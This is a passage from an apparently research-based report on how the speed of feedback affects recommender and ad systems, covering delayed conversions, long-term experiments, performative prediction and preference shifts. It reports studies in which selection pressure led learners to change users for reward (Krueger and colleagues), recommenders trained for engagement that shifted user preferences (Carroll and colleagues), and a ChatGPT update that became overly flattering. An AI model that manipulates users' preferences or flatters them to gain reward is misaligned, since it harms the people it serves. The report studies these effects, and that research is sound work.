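The reason is unclear because Liu and colleagues do not report how old the batch model was or how they calculated the percentage. A live service constantly receives new ads and users that an old model was not trained on, whereas two days of Criteo's data may have contained little that was new. The batch model may also have been much more than two days old. If so, daily retraining might have recovered much of the difference, and the live result would be poor evidence for updating by the minute.

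More recent results are just as inconsistent. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models that updated every ten minutes with models that went an hour without updates. The hour without updates lowered AUC by 1.29% on production data from ByteDance and by 0.19% on another set of ad data. On Criteo data the loss was 2.24%, far more than the differences between update intervals in the Monolith simulation.

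Part of the explanation may be that these experiments change volume along with frequency. A model that updates more often has also trained on more reactions by the time it is tested. Yu and colleagues started each round from a model saved on the first day, and a model with so little training could improve quickly from extra data, even old data. A cleaner experiment would give both models the same number of reactions and vary only when they could use them. The Yahoo simulation by Mao and colleagues came closer to this, and in it, updating hourly instead of every minute reduced clicks by only about 1.5%.

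The AUC also measures prediction rather than influence. A model can raise its AUC by learning who is about to buy running shoes, but an ad may make little difference to people who would have bought them anyway. To measure influence, the company would have to compare people who saw the ad with similar people who did not. Still, small AUC gains can be valuable. Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

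Live results from news sites measure clicks directly, but they rarely isolate the effect of update frequency. Li and colleagues tested their bandit on a log from Yahoo's front page, where the site had shown articles to some visitors at random. They kept only the events in which the bandit would have chosen the article the visitor saw, and the bandit learned from those. It collected 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored who the reader was. Both bandits could learn from every event kept for them, so the advantage came from more detailed information about readers, not from more frequent updates.

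Microsoft began using a similar system on its news site MSN in January 2016. Its researchers Agarwal and Langford report that clicks rose by 26%. The system revised its model every five minutes, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Debuts Machine Learning To Optimize Content, Ads, Ecommerce*, but it also began to personalise the choice of articles. The increase is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened with hourly or daily revisions.

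### A model can react without updating

A recommender can respond to what someone did a minute ago even if nobody has retrained it for days. The model contains general rules, such as "people who have just watched two cooking videos often want a third". If its inputs include the person's latest actions, its recommendations change as soon as the person does something new.

*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that ranks ads for about 100,000 requests a second. The company retrains it only once a day, and the newest reactions in its training data are one to two days old when it makes predictions. In a seven-day live test, it still produced 2.96% more clicks than the previous system.

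Ploshkin and colleagues also measured how the delay affects prediction error. They stopped training the model and tested it on data from up to four days after its training data ended, while still giving it each user's latest history. In the main comparison, the model's error was 0.81% lower than the previous system's, and this advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day of delay. Four days without retraining would therefore remove about a quarter of the advantage. In another experiment, they cut the number of recent actions the model could examine in detail from 256 to eight. This raised its error by 0.34%, nearly seven times the increase from a day's delay in training.

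ByteDance updated Monolith's parameters for individual users and items about every minute, but updated the parameters shared by all users only once a day. Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from the slower updates. The fast updates seem to have been useful mainly for tracking particular people and new content. General patterns in what people respond to changed slowly enough for a daily update.

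The Chinese video app Kuaishou has adopted another arrangement, in which a user's recent behaviour prompts a large model to prepare and store a new list of ads, and the live service then chooses from that list. *OneLatent* (2026) reports that advertising spending rose by about 5% in a September 2026 test, but the test compared whole systems and did not vary the update frequency.

A feedback limit that covered only retraining would not stop these fast reactions. A company could retrain its model once a month and still show a distressed person more distressing videos within seconds of the first click, if the model had already learned that such people keep watching. To prevent this, the limit would also have to cover how recent the model's inputs can be and how soon stored information about each person can change.

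## How delayed signals change what gets optimized

A system that updates every minute still has to wait for slow reactions. ByteDance's Monolith stores a record of what it showed each person because, as Liu and colleagues point out, someone may take several days to decide to buy an item. These delays slow learning and also affect what companies optimize, since companies tend to use the signals that arrive first, even when they care more about what happens months later.

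### The cost in learning speed

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how much a delay adds to a bandit's regret. When rewards are stable, an old result for an option is as informative as a new one, so the paper's method keeps a queue of results for each option. If the bandit picks an option that has a result in its queue, it learns from that result and picks again. If the queue is empty, the system shows the option to people until a result arrives.

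The bandit therefore learns just as it would without a delay, and the only extra cost comes from people who see a weak option while the system waits. Let Δ_i be the average reward lost each time the system shows option i instead of the best one, and let G_i be the largest number of results for option i that are outstanding at any time. Then, on average,

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + (Δ₁G₁ + Δ₂G₂ + … + Δ_K G_K)

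Suppose a site tests two sign-up pages on 10,000 visitors a day. One page gets 5.5% of visitors to sign up and the other 5%, and the results arrive a week late. At most 70,000 results are outstanding at once, so the site loses at most 0.005 × 70,000 = 350 sign-ups to the delay, however long the site runs. The actual loss is probably smaller. If the site splits its visitors evenly, the sample-size rule requires about six days of results. With the delay, the system learns the same thing on day 13 instead of day 6, and the site loses 175 sign-ups during the extra week of even splitting. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 200,000 sign-ups the better page would bring in over a year.

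Delay is much more harmful in the adversarial version of the problem, where an old result may be no guide to an option's current reward. Joulani and his co-authors handle this version by running many copies of the bandit, each waiting for the result of one decision before making another. With 70,000 results outstanding (G), the site needs about 70,000 copies, and over a million decisions each copy makes only about 14. If regret without delay is about √T, regret with delay is about √(G + 1) times as large. For a million decisions, it rises from about 1,000 to about 265,000, leaving out constants.

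Joulani and colleagues could not prove that a bandit must lose this much, but *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) cites later work that settled the question. With K options and a fixed delay of d decisions, the worst-case regret is at least on the order of the larger of √(KT) and √(dT log K). In the example, the second figure is about 220,000. The best methods come within a constant factor of this limit. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) describes one that also does nearly as well as possible when rewards are stable, so an operator does not need to know in advance which kind of audience it has.

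As with slow updates, the cost for a real site depends on how long its options and its audience's tastes last.

### When "not yet" looks like "no"

Joulani and colleagues assume that the delay does not depend on the outcome, but in advertising it does. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) notes that clicks arrive within seconds, whereas conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) take hours or days. People who never buy send no signal, so they can't be distinguished from people who haven't bought yet, and a recent ad looks less effective than it is.

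Differences in delay can reverse the ranking of two ads. Suppose that 10% of the people who click on an ad for a sofa buy it within a month, but only a fifth of these buyers buy it on the first day. For a lamp, 5% buy within a month, four fifths of them on the first day. After one day, the sofa ad has a purchase rate of 2% and the lamp ad 4%. A system that counted "no purchase yet" as "no purchase" would drop the better ad. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) shows that learning becomes substantially harder when delays depend on rewards in this way.

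The system could wait a month for complete results, but its model would then be a month out of date. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) reports that Twitter trained its ad models continuously, even though some reactions came a day late, because click rates shifted with special events and new campaigns.

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) proposed adding a second model that predicts how long buyers take. If p is the probability that a click leads to a purchase within a month, and F(t) is the share of those purchases that arrive within time t, then the purchase rate after time t is

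observed rate = p × F(t)

For the sofa ad, the observed rate is 2% and F is 20% after one day, so p is 10%. The system has to learn F from past purchases, because an observed rate of 2% could also come from an ad with few buyers who all buy at once. Under the same model, someone who clicked on the sofa ad yesterday and has not bought anything still has about an 8% chance of buying, which is too high to count that person as a "no". Another correction, which *MTL-MHOL* (2026) uses as a benchmark, gives recent purchases more weight in training and recent non-purchases less, to make up for the purchases still to come.

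*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou now handles delayed purchases. The main model learns from each click after a short wait, an hour in most of the tests. Purchases that arrive later, up to 30 days after the click, train only a separate model of delays. That model allows for changes in traffic, since a surge of clicks yesterday would make one-day delays look unusually common today.

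The researchers used Criteo's ad data to compare the method with two other models. One never received data on late purchases, and the other received every click's 30-day outcome immediately, which is impossible in practice. Their AUC scores were close, at 83.5 and 84.3. The new method closed 82% of that gap and 90% of the gap in prediction error. In an eight-day live test at Kuaishou, the method produced 2.1% more conversions and 1.9% more revenue than the company's previous system, which already corrected for delays. Kuaishou then adopted it for all traffic.

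So a delay of up to a month only slightly reduces this kind of system's performance, because many purchases come early and Kuaishou can match each one to the time of its click. That matching is harder with reports like Apple's, which hide the exact timing.

### Effects that arrive after the test

These corrections work because the company knows which late outcome it wants to predict. Often, though, the score leaves out a late effect entirely. Suppose an app sends more notifications, which bring each user back two extra times in the first week. People then start to mute them, and each user makes 0.2 fewer visits in every later week. A one-week test shows a gain of two visits per user, but after a year there is a net loss of about eight. Adding more users to the test would only make its misleading result more precise. Regret, habit and loss of trust can all arrive too late for a short test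 to measure. When an update made ChatGPT overly flattering in 2025, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Google ran into this problem with search ads. Showing more ads brings in more clicks at once, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them, which researchers call ad blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why a longer A/B test was not enough to measure this. If people who see more ads click on a smaller share of them, the extra ads may be worse, or the people may have become less likely to click on ads. This change in behavior is usually much smaller than the direct effect of the ads, and seasonal swings can hide it.

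To solve this, the researchers showed both groups the same ads after the test ended, so any remaining difference in how readily people clicked had to come from what they had learned during the test. To track this learning during the test, the researchers added a group drawn afresh each day from people who almost always saw the ordinary ads. Each day, this group and the long-term group both saw the new ads, but only the long-term group had had weeks to get used to them.

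In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) applied this method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads, usually for about three months each. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level and depended on the quality of the ads they had seen and clicked on before, including the pages the ads led to. Google used the results to build a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from short-term metrics. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

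Google's interests and its users' interests coincided here because annoyed users clicked on fewer ads. Where people put up with ads, a long-term measure gives a company less reason to remove them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the ads increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%. But reactions to ads can take a long time to develop. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months.

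### How often short and long tests disagree

Sigerson and colleagues also collected experiments in which a change looked bad at first and good later, or the reverse.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook ranked some users' feeds with fewer quality signals | After a month, most measures of activity were higher | After two years, activity was lower |
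| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower | After three months, watch time was higher than in a holdout group |

In the feed experiment, switching off the signals against click-bait and against pages that exist mainly to carry ads had the biggest early effect. A one-month test would therefore have favoured bringing click-bait back. Bing found a similar pattern when it deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The bug that raised Bing's queries and revenue would probably have made people come back less often too if it had lasted.

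Such reversals seem to be rare. Most of the industry experts at the workshop behind the paper did not see them as a common problem and thought that publications exaggerate them because reversals make interesting stories. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

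Two months may be too short to find the reversals that matter, because the Facebook results took a year or two to appear. Companies also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long tests that remain are not a fair sample. The known exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality, which makes short tests least reliable for judging whether people are better off with more click-bait or less.

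### Predicting the late outcome

A surrogate can shorten the wait. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early signals into one prediction, called a surrogate index. A company would build one for subscriptions as follows.

1. It collects past data on people whose early behaviour and eventual renewal it already knows.
2. It fits a model that predicts renewal from the early behaviour.
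3. It runs a short experiment and uses the model to predict renewal for each person in it.
4. It compares the average prediction for people who got the new version with the average for those who did not.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions this requires. The experiment must compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. Early behaviour must capture everything about the new version that affects renewal (surrogacy). The link between early behaviour and renewal must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment (comparability).

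Surrogacy often fails. For example, people with a lot of free time watch more videos and are also more likely to renew, so past data makes watching look more valuable than it is. If a new autoplay feature gets everyone to watch more, the index will predict more renewals even if the feature annoys people. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that engagement can rise while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change causes a further problem because it keeps affecting people after the early signals have come in.

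Optimizing a surrogate can also break comparability, which is another instance of Goodhart's law, with the prediction as the proxy. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. If the company starts sending a notification every seven days, day-7 activity will rise, but it may no longer predict day-60 activity well.

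The surrogate index works fairly well in practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared predictions from two weeks of Netflix data with results after two months. Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% had a significant positive effect after two months. But the index identified only 65% of all the changes that had such an effect, so Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to get the same total gain as from two-month tests. The 95% agreement at Netflix looks more reassuring than these figures because it includes many tests in which neither the early nor the late result justified a launch.

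*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested surrogates over a longer period, using them to decide which customers to target. After the first month, estimates based on the surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. Sigerson and colleagues add that the comparison between the surrogate policy and one based on the true outcome had low statistical power. Researchers are still developing better methods, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls estimating long-term effects from short-term data a fundamental problem of modern experimentation.

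### Spotify's impatient bandit

Surrogates can also guide a bandit as it chooses what to show. Spotify wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would keep listening to, and measured success by the number of days a person listened in the 60 days after discovering a show. Waiting 60 days made Spotify slow to recognise good new shows, but a quick proxy, such as whether a person came back the next day, could favour the wrong ones.

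*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses each day's listening data as it arrives. It first learns from older shows how listening on one day relates to listening on later days. For a new show, it starts with a wide range of plausible values for average listening and narrows the range every day. After 10 days of data, its predictions were already fairly accurate.

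In simulations based on real listening data for 200 shows, a bandit that used only next-day returns kept choosing poor shows. A bandit that waited for the full 60-day results did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The new method did only slightly worse than a hypothetical bandit that knew each 60-day result immediately. When the researchers replaced one show every day, the bandit that waited never caught up, and the new method had less than half the regret of either alternative.

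Spotify then tested the idea in its app for two months with hundreds of millions of users. The live version used the same predictions to rank a shelf of podcasts, but it did not deliberately try out uncertain shows. The control group's system learned only from complete 60-day results. For recently released shows, each recommendation shown on a user's screen led to over 50% more days of listening in the next 60 days than in the control group. Across all shows the increase was 7%, although people discovered slightly fewer new shows per recommendation. Spotify later adopted the method for podcast recommendations worldwide.

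A delay in the final outcome therefore does little to restrain a system that receives informative signals along the way. To slow Spotify's system by 60 days, a feedback limit would also have to withhold the daily listening data.

### Are slower signals safer?

The experiments at Google, Facebook and YouTube changed which outcome the company measured, not how late a given signal arrived, so they don't show that slower feedback makes systems safer. If a regulator required a site to delay its click data by 60 days, the site would still optimize for clicks and, with a stable audience, would learn to use the same teasing headlines two months later.

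A rule that made companies wait 60 days for click data might help indirectly, because a company would then lose no time by measuring something that takes 60 days to happen, such as whether people are still reading the site. But the company might still choose a short-run metric because it is easier to measure, as Bing's engineers did.

Measuring later outcomes has its own risk. A system with a 60-day reward, unlike one rewarded for a first click, can gain by changing what a person will want in two months, so it may have an incentive to shift people's preferences. Spotify's approach is openly designed to form listening habits, on the theory that these contribute to long-term satisfaction. That may well be true of most podcasts, but the reward is the same for a show someone loves and for one they wish they could stop listening to.

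The Spotify test does not show that the system changed anyone's tastes for the worse. The system scored each show separately instead of planning a series of recommendations to change what a listener likes, and the test measured listening, not whether people were glad of their new habits. We therefore cannot determine from the test how much of the 50% gain came from a better match with existing tastes.

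A late signal protects people only if it reflects the harm. Kuaishou's ad system waits up to 30 days for a purchase and counts it as a success even if the buyer regrets it. The company could count only purchases that buyers had not returned by the end of the same 30 days, which would capture some of that regret without delaying the signal further.

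## When a system adapts faster or slower than the people it acts on

People also adapt to optimizing systems. Sellers rewrite their listings when a search ranking changes, and someone who sees too many cooking videos may start to skip even the good ones. Which side steers the other depends partly on which adapts faster.

### Who leads and who follows

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds, so the leader can choose a move with the likely response in mind. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to study a company that trains a model and the people who change their behaviour to get a better result from it. One of its examples is a spam filter.

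Suppose the company leaves each filter in place for months. Spammers then have time to try many wordings and settle on the ones that get through. The company is the leader, and its best choice is the filter that works best after the spammers have adapted to it.

Now suppose the company retrains the filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. The spammers are now the leaders and the company is the follower. A wording that beats the current filter is of little use, because the company will soon train a new filter on emails with that wording. The spammers do best to send emails that will cause the company to train a lenient filter.

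Fast updating can therefore let people steer a system. Ride-hailing drivers have sometimes done this by logging off together. The app's pricing algorithm raises fares when drivers are scarce, so the group waits for the increase and then logs back on.

A company may also be better off as the follower. Zrnic and colleagues work through a case in which a company uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's features, and people can shift those features to get a higher prediction. With a single feature, if everyone raises it by b, the best-fitting model gives the feature only 1/(1 + b²) of its true weight. People therefore gain b/(1 + b²), which is highest when b is 1. (The model has no constant term, which could otherwise absorb a shift common to everyone.)

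Suppose people can raise the feature by up to 2. If they lead, they gain 0.5 by raising it by only 1, because going further would make the company reduce the weight too much. If the company leads, the model is already fixed when people act, so they raise the feature by the full 2. The company expects this and sets a low weight in advance, so people gain only 0.4. The company also loses more from the manipulation, 0.4 instead of 0.25.

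A similar result can be proved for logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, when only people whose true answer is "no" can change their features. Neither side does worse when the people lead, and sometimes both do better. In simulations, both sides gained when people could change their features a lot and true "yes" cases made up 10% or 50% of the population. When "yes" cases made up 90%, or people could change their features only half as much, the order made no difference in the long run. In models like these, a cap on update frequency could hurt both sides by turning the company from a follower into a leader.

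### Can someone steer a feed?

These results assume a wide gap between the two speeds. They also assume that people notice how well they are doing, know what result they want and learn well enough for their average regret to shrink towards zero. Spammers come close to this because they can count clicks, want more of them and can try hundreds of wordings.

Someone scrolling a feed is in a weaker position because they never see what the feed would have shown if they had skipped a video, and they may not know whether an evening of watching was worth it. The theory also treats the whole population as one player, but a single user barely affects a model trained on millions of people. They can still change the history the system stores about them.

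People do try to influence what these systems learn about them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, asked 750 people to listen to songs on a custom-built music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of participants reported using similar tactics on the platforms they normally use. Some ignored content they liked so that they would not see too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. But a sizeable share did not consciously do any of this.

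The assumption that people notice and adapt seems to hold for many users. The experiment did not test whether they adapt well, because it gave participants a description of the algorithm, which real platforms rarely provide.

A delay can take away the reason to try. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study people who accept a worse result now in order to mislead a system and do better later. For example, a shopper who would pay $50 might refuse a price of $40 in the hope of a lower offer tomorrow. Suppose each round matters to the shopper only γ times as much as the one before, and the seller learns of each decision D rounds late. The most the shopper can gain by misleading the seller is then

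γ^D/(1 − γ)

where 1 is the highest possible payoff from one round. If γ is 0.9, the limit is about 0.98 with a delay of 22 rounds, 0.10 with 44 and 0.01 with 66. After a long enough delay, the shopper might as well respond honestly.

The seller would then learn more accurately what the shopper is willing to pay. The delay adds only on the order of 1/(1 − γ) to the seller's regret, or ten rounds' worth, ignoring constants and logarithms. A feedback limit that delays reactions could therefore weaken one of people's few defences against a system that exploits their reactions.

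### When a model changes its own training data

In the cases so far, people have changed their behaviour but not their aims. A recommender may also change what people watch or want, and then train on the result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory of models that affect the data they predict. A prediction that someone will like a video can come true because it leads the app to display the video prominently. A prediction of light traffic can turn out false because drivers respond by switching to that road.

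Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a week people will spend on football videos, and promotes football more when the prediction is higher. People would watch 10 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. The first model predicts 10 minutes, which raises viewing to 15. The next predicts 15, which raises viewing to 17.5, and later models approach 20.

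At 20 minutes the app has reached a stable point, where the model fits the data that its own use produces. The company sees nothing in the data that would make it change the prediction, even though the promotion causes half the viewing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. If each predicted minute instead added 1.2 minutes of viewing, the predictions would rise from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep rising until something outside the model stopped them.

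In general, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and γ is how sharply the error that training minimizes curves around its minimum (not the shopper's discount, above). β is how much the slope of that error can change when the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is one half in the football example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. The neural networks in large recommenders do not satisfy the assumption about curvature, so the theorem is at best a rough guide to them.

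*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways for a company to retrain a model on people's reactions. "Greedy deploy" releases a new model after each reaction, while "lazy deploy" collects more and more reactions between releases. According to the paper's bounds, greedy deploy needs about 100 times as many reactions and releases to cut the model's expected squared distance from the stable point to a hundredth. If the number of reactions per release grows with the square of the number of releases so far, lazy deploy needs only about 10 times as many releases for the same improvement, but 1,000 times as many reactions.

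These are upper bounds, and in simulations the greedy method did better when the model had a weak effect on people. The lazy method did better when the effect was strong, because it let the company fit each model properly before releasing it and changing the data again. In a credit-scoring simulation where applicants altered their data heavily, the lazy method came much closer to the stable point with the same number of reactions.

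When the convergence condition holds, both methods end at the same stable point. A rule forcing the app to wait between releases would change how it reached 20 minutes of football, but people would still end up watching 20 minutes. If the app affected people strongly, the rule might even help it reach that point with less data.

After release, a company can reduce its model's prediction error by predicting people better as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing people so that they are easier to predict, which they call steering. Repeated retraining changes people, but it does not search for changes that would reduce the error. A company that releases several models and keeps the one with the best results is searching for such changes, whether it intends to or not.

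### Selection can reward changing people

Early experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how this can happen. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

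Their main test is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it either cooperates or defects and gets one of these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, and simple learners trained this way almost always did. The researchers want defection in this test because cooperating stands for changing users now to profit from them later.

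The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side and, after each interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 at each step, while one that always defects scores −0.5, so the outer loop favours cooperators even though no learner takes future rewards into account.

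Cooperation was more common with shorter intervals between rounds of selection. Shorter intervals also gave the outer loop more chances to select, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from the effect of the amount of selection. Some learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step. Cooperation was also more common in larger populations, which were more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

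Ordinary A/B tests can work the same way. Suppose a company trains ten recommenders on immediate clicks and keeps the one whose users are most active after a month. If one makes people more dependent on the app, the company will tend to keep it, even though the engineers neither intended this nor trained the model for it. To prevent this, a company would have to limit not only how often it retrains each model but also how many versions it compares and how often it picks a winner.

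Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a type of article always increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers ran 20 learners at a time, with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. A single type of user usually dominated within a few hundred steps.

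Selection caused more drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Only fairly capable recommenders seem to have benefited from changing their users. The simulation included drift by design, so the results show that selection can increase such drift, but not that real readers drift this way.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that changes one set of users then moves on, so another learner gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop, although it still occurred up to 20% of the time with small populations and very short intervals. In the news recommender, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift. They think the method is unsuitable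 there because the groups of users become less alike, so a recommender suited to one group is wrong for the next.

A company could do something similar by assigning people to a different version every day, so that no version benefits from its lasting effects on them. But a company that reshuffled everyone could not detect slow harm. Google's researchers could measure ad blindness only because some people saw the same version for weeks.

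### Slowing or penalizing shifts in preferences

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), researchers at Facebook and Harvard, study drift in a more realistic type of recommender. It describes each user and item with a list of numbers and recommends items that match the user. They prove that if users drift towards what they already like, the system has no stable point and its description of the user becomes more and more extreme. In simulations, the system found problematic content and promoted it to interested users even when such content made up only 0.1% of all items.

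The proof relies on the strong assumption that a user's true liking for an item is always somewhat more extreme than the system's current estimate. In the model, each correction to the estimate also makes the user's taste more extreme, so amplification follows almost directly from the assumption.

In simulations, amplification slowed when the system made its updates smaller over time. It still updated after every reaction, but changed its description of the user less each time. The researchers did not test this on Facebook because they considered it infeasible to change the live system's parameters. Instead, they lowered the ranking scores of borderline nudity by 90% for users who had been seeing a lot of it. In a three-week experiment with 37,000 people in each group, these users saw less of it and interacted up to 2% more with content overall. This supports showing people less of such content,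 but the experiment did not test whether slower learning would help.

A company could also try to predict how a recommender will change people before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past recommendations and choices to estimate how users' preferences change, then use it to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender. They judge the changes by estimating how much users would have valued the recommended items with their original preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. A recommender that scores well on both measures has probably not relied on changing what people want.

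They tested the method on simulated users. The table shows total engagement under each set of preferences.

| Recommender trained for | Preferences it produced | Original preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

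The recommender trained for long-term engagement achieved the most engagement, but only by showing people things they would originally have valued at about zero. It pushed users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Training for immediate engagement had the same effect to a lesser degree, so optimizing for the short term does not fully prevent a system from changing people. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%.

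Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that this isn't true of all real settings. Random items are also a questionable standard, since a good recommender may help someone who would never have found jazz by chance come to love it. The method needs data from many different recommenders, and modeling real people might require far more histories than the 10,000 simulated ones in the study. A feedback limit that reduced this data would make harmful shifts harder to detect in advance.

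### Do real recommenders change what people want?

Field studies mostly measure political views, and their results are mixed. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the recommendations had little effect on attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, too short to test the gradual drift in Krueger's and Carroll's simulations.

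*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) used automated accounts to separate YouTube's influence from users' own choices. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, however long the history was. The homepage changed more slowly. The sidebar therefore adapts quickly enough for users to steer it if they want to, as in the model by Zrnic and colleagues. The study also concludes that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. But bots have no preferences to change, so the experiment could not test whether months of recommendations had helped form those preferences.

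The strongest evidence of lasting influence comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching had no detectable effect on which party they identified with.

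Switching in the other direction, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, had little effect on people's views. The algorithm on X had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so their chronological feeds still contained the activists' posts. This may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

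The experiment suggests that the timing of a feedback limit matters. If a regulator limited the feedback X's algorithm learns from after people had already followed the activists, those people would keep seeing the activists' posts even if the algorithm stopped learning altogether. The experiment did not vary how quickly the algorithm learned from reactions, and it does not establish that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because of those reactions.

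## What faster audience measurement did to media and political persuasion

Advertisers, broadcasters and campaigns measured their audiences long before software did it for them. Over about a century, the delay between publishing something and learning how people reacted fell from weeks to seconds. This history shows how whole industries changed as their feedback sped up, but it is weak evidence that faster feedback caused those changes, because new ways of measuring usually arrived alongside new competitors and technology.

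### From mailed coupons to people meters

The table lists the main steps in the United States. Dates and sample sizes are approximate.

| Method | In use from | Delay | Whose reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed mail-order coupons | Late 1800s | Days to weeks | Everyone who sent one in |
| Program analyzer | Late 1930s | Results the same day | About ten listeners at a time |
| Nielsen's national radio meters | 1942 | Weeks | 1,000 homes |
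| Daily national television ratings | 1973 | A day | 1,200 homes |
| People meters | 1987 | A day | 2,000 homes, soon 4,000 |
| Live newsroom dashboards | Late 2000s | Seconds | Every visitor to the site |

Mail-order advertisers printed a code, called a key, on the coupon in each ad to identify the version and the magazine. They used the returned coupons to calculate what each reply had cost. Without keys, they could tell at most whether total sales had risen. The copywriter Claude Hopkins wrote in *Scientific Advertising* (1923) that a new headline often multiplied an ad's returns by five or ten. He described the ads that advertisers kept after this testing as having small type, little empty space and only pictures that helped to sell.

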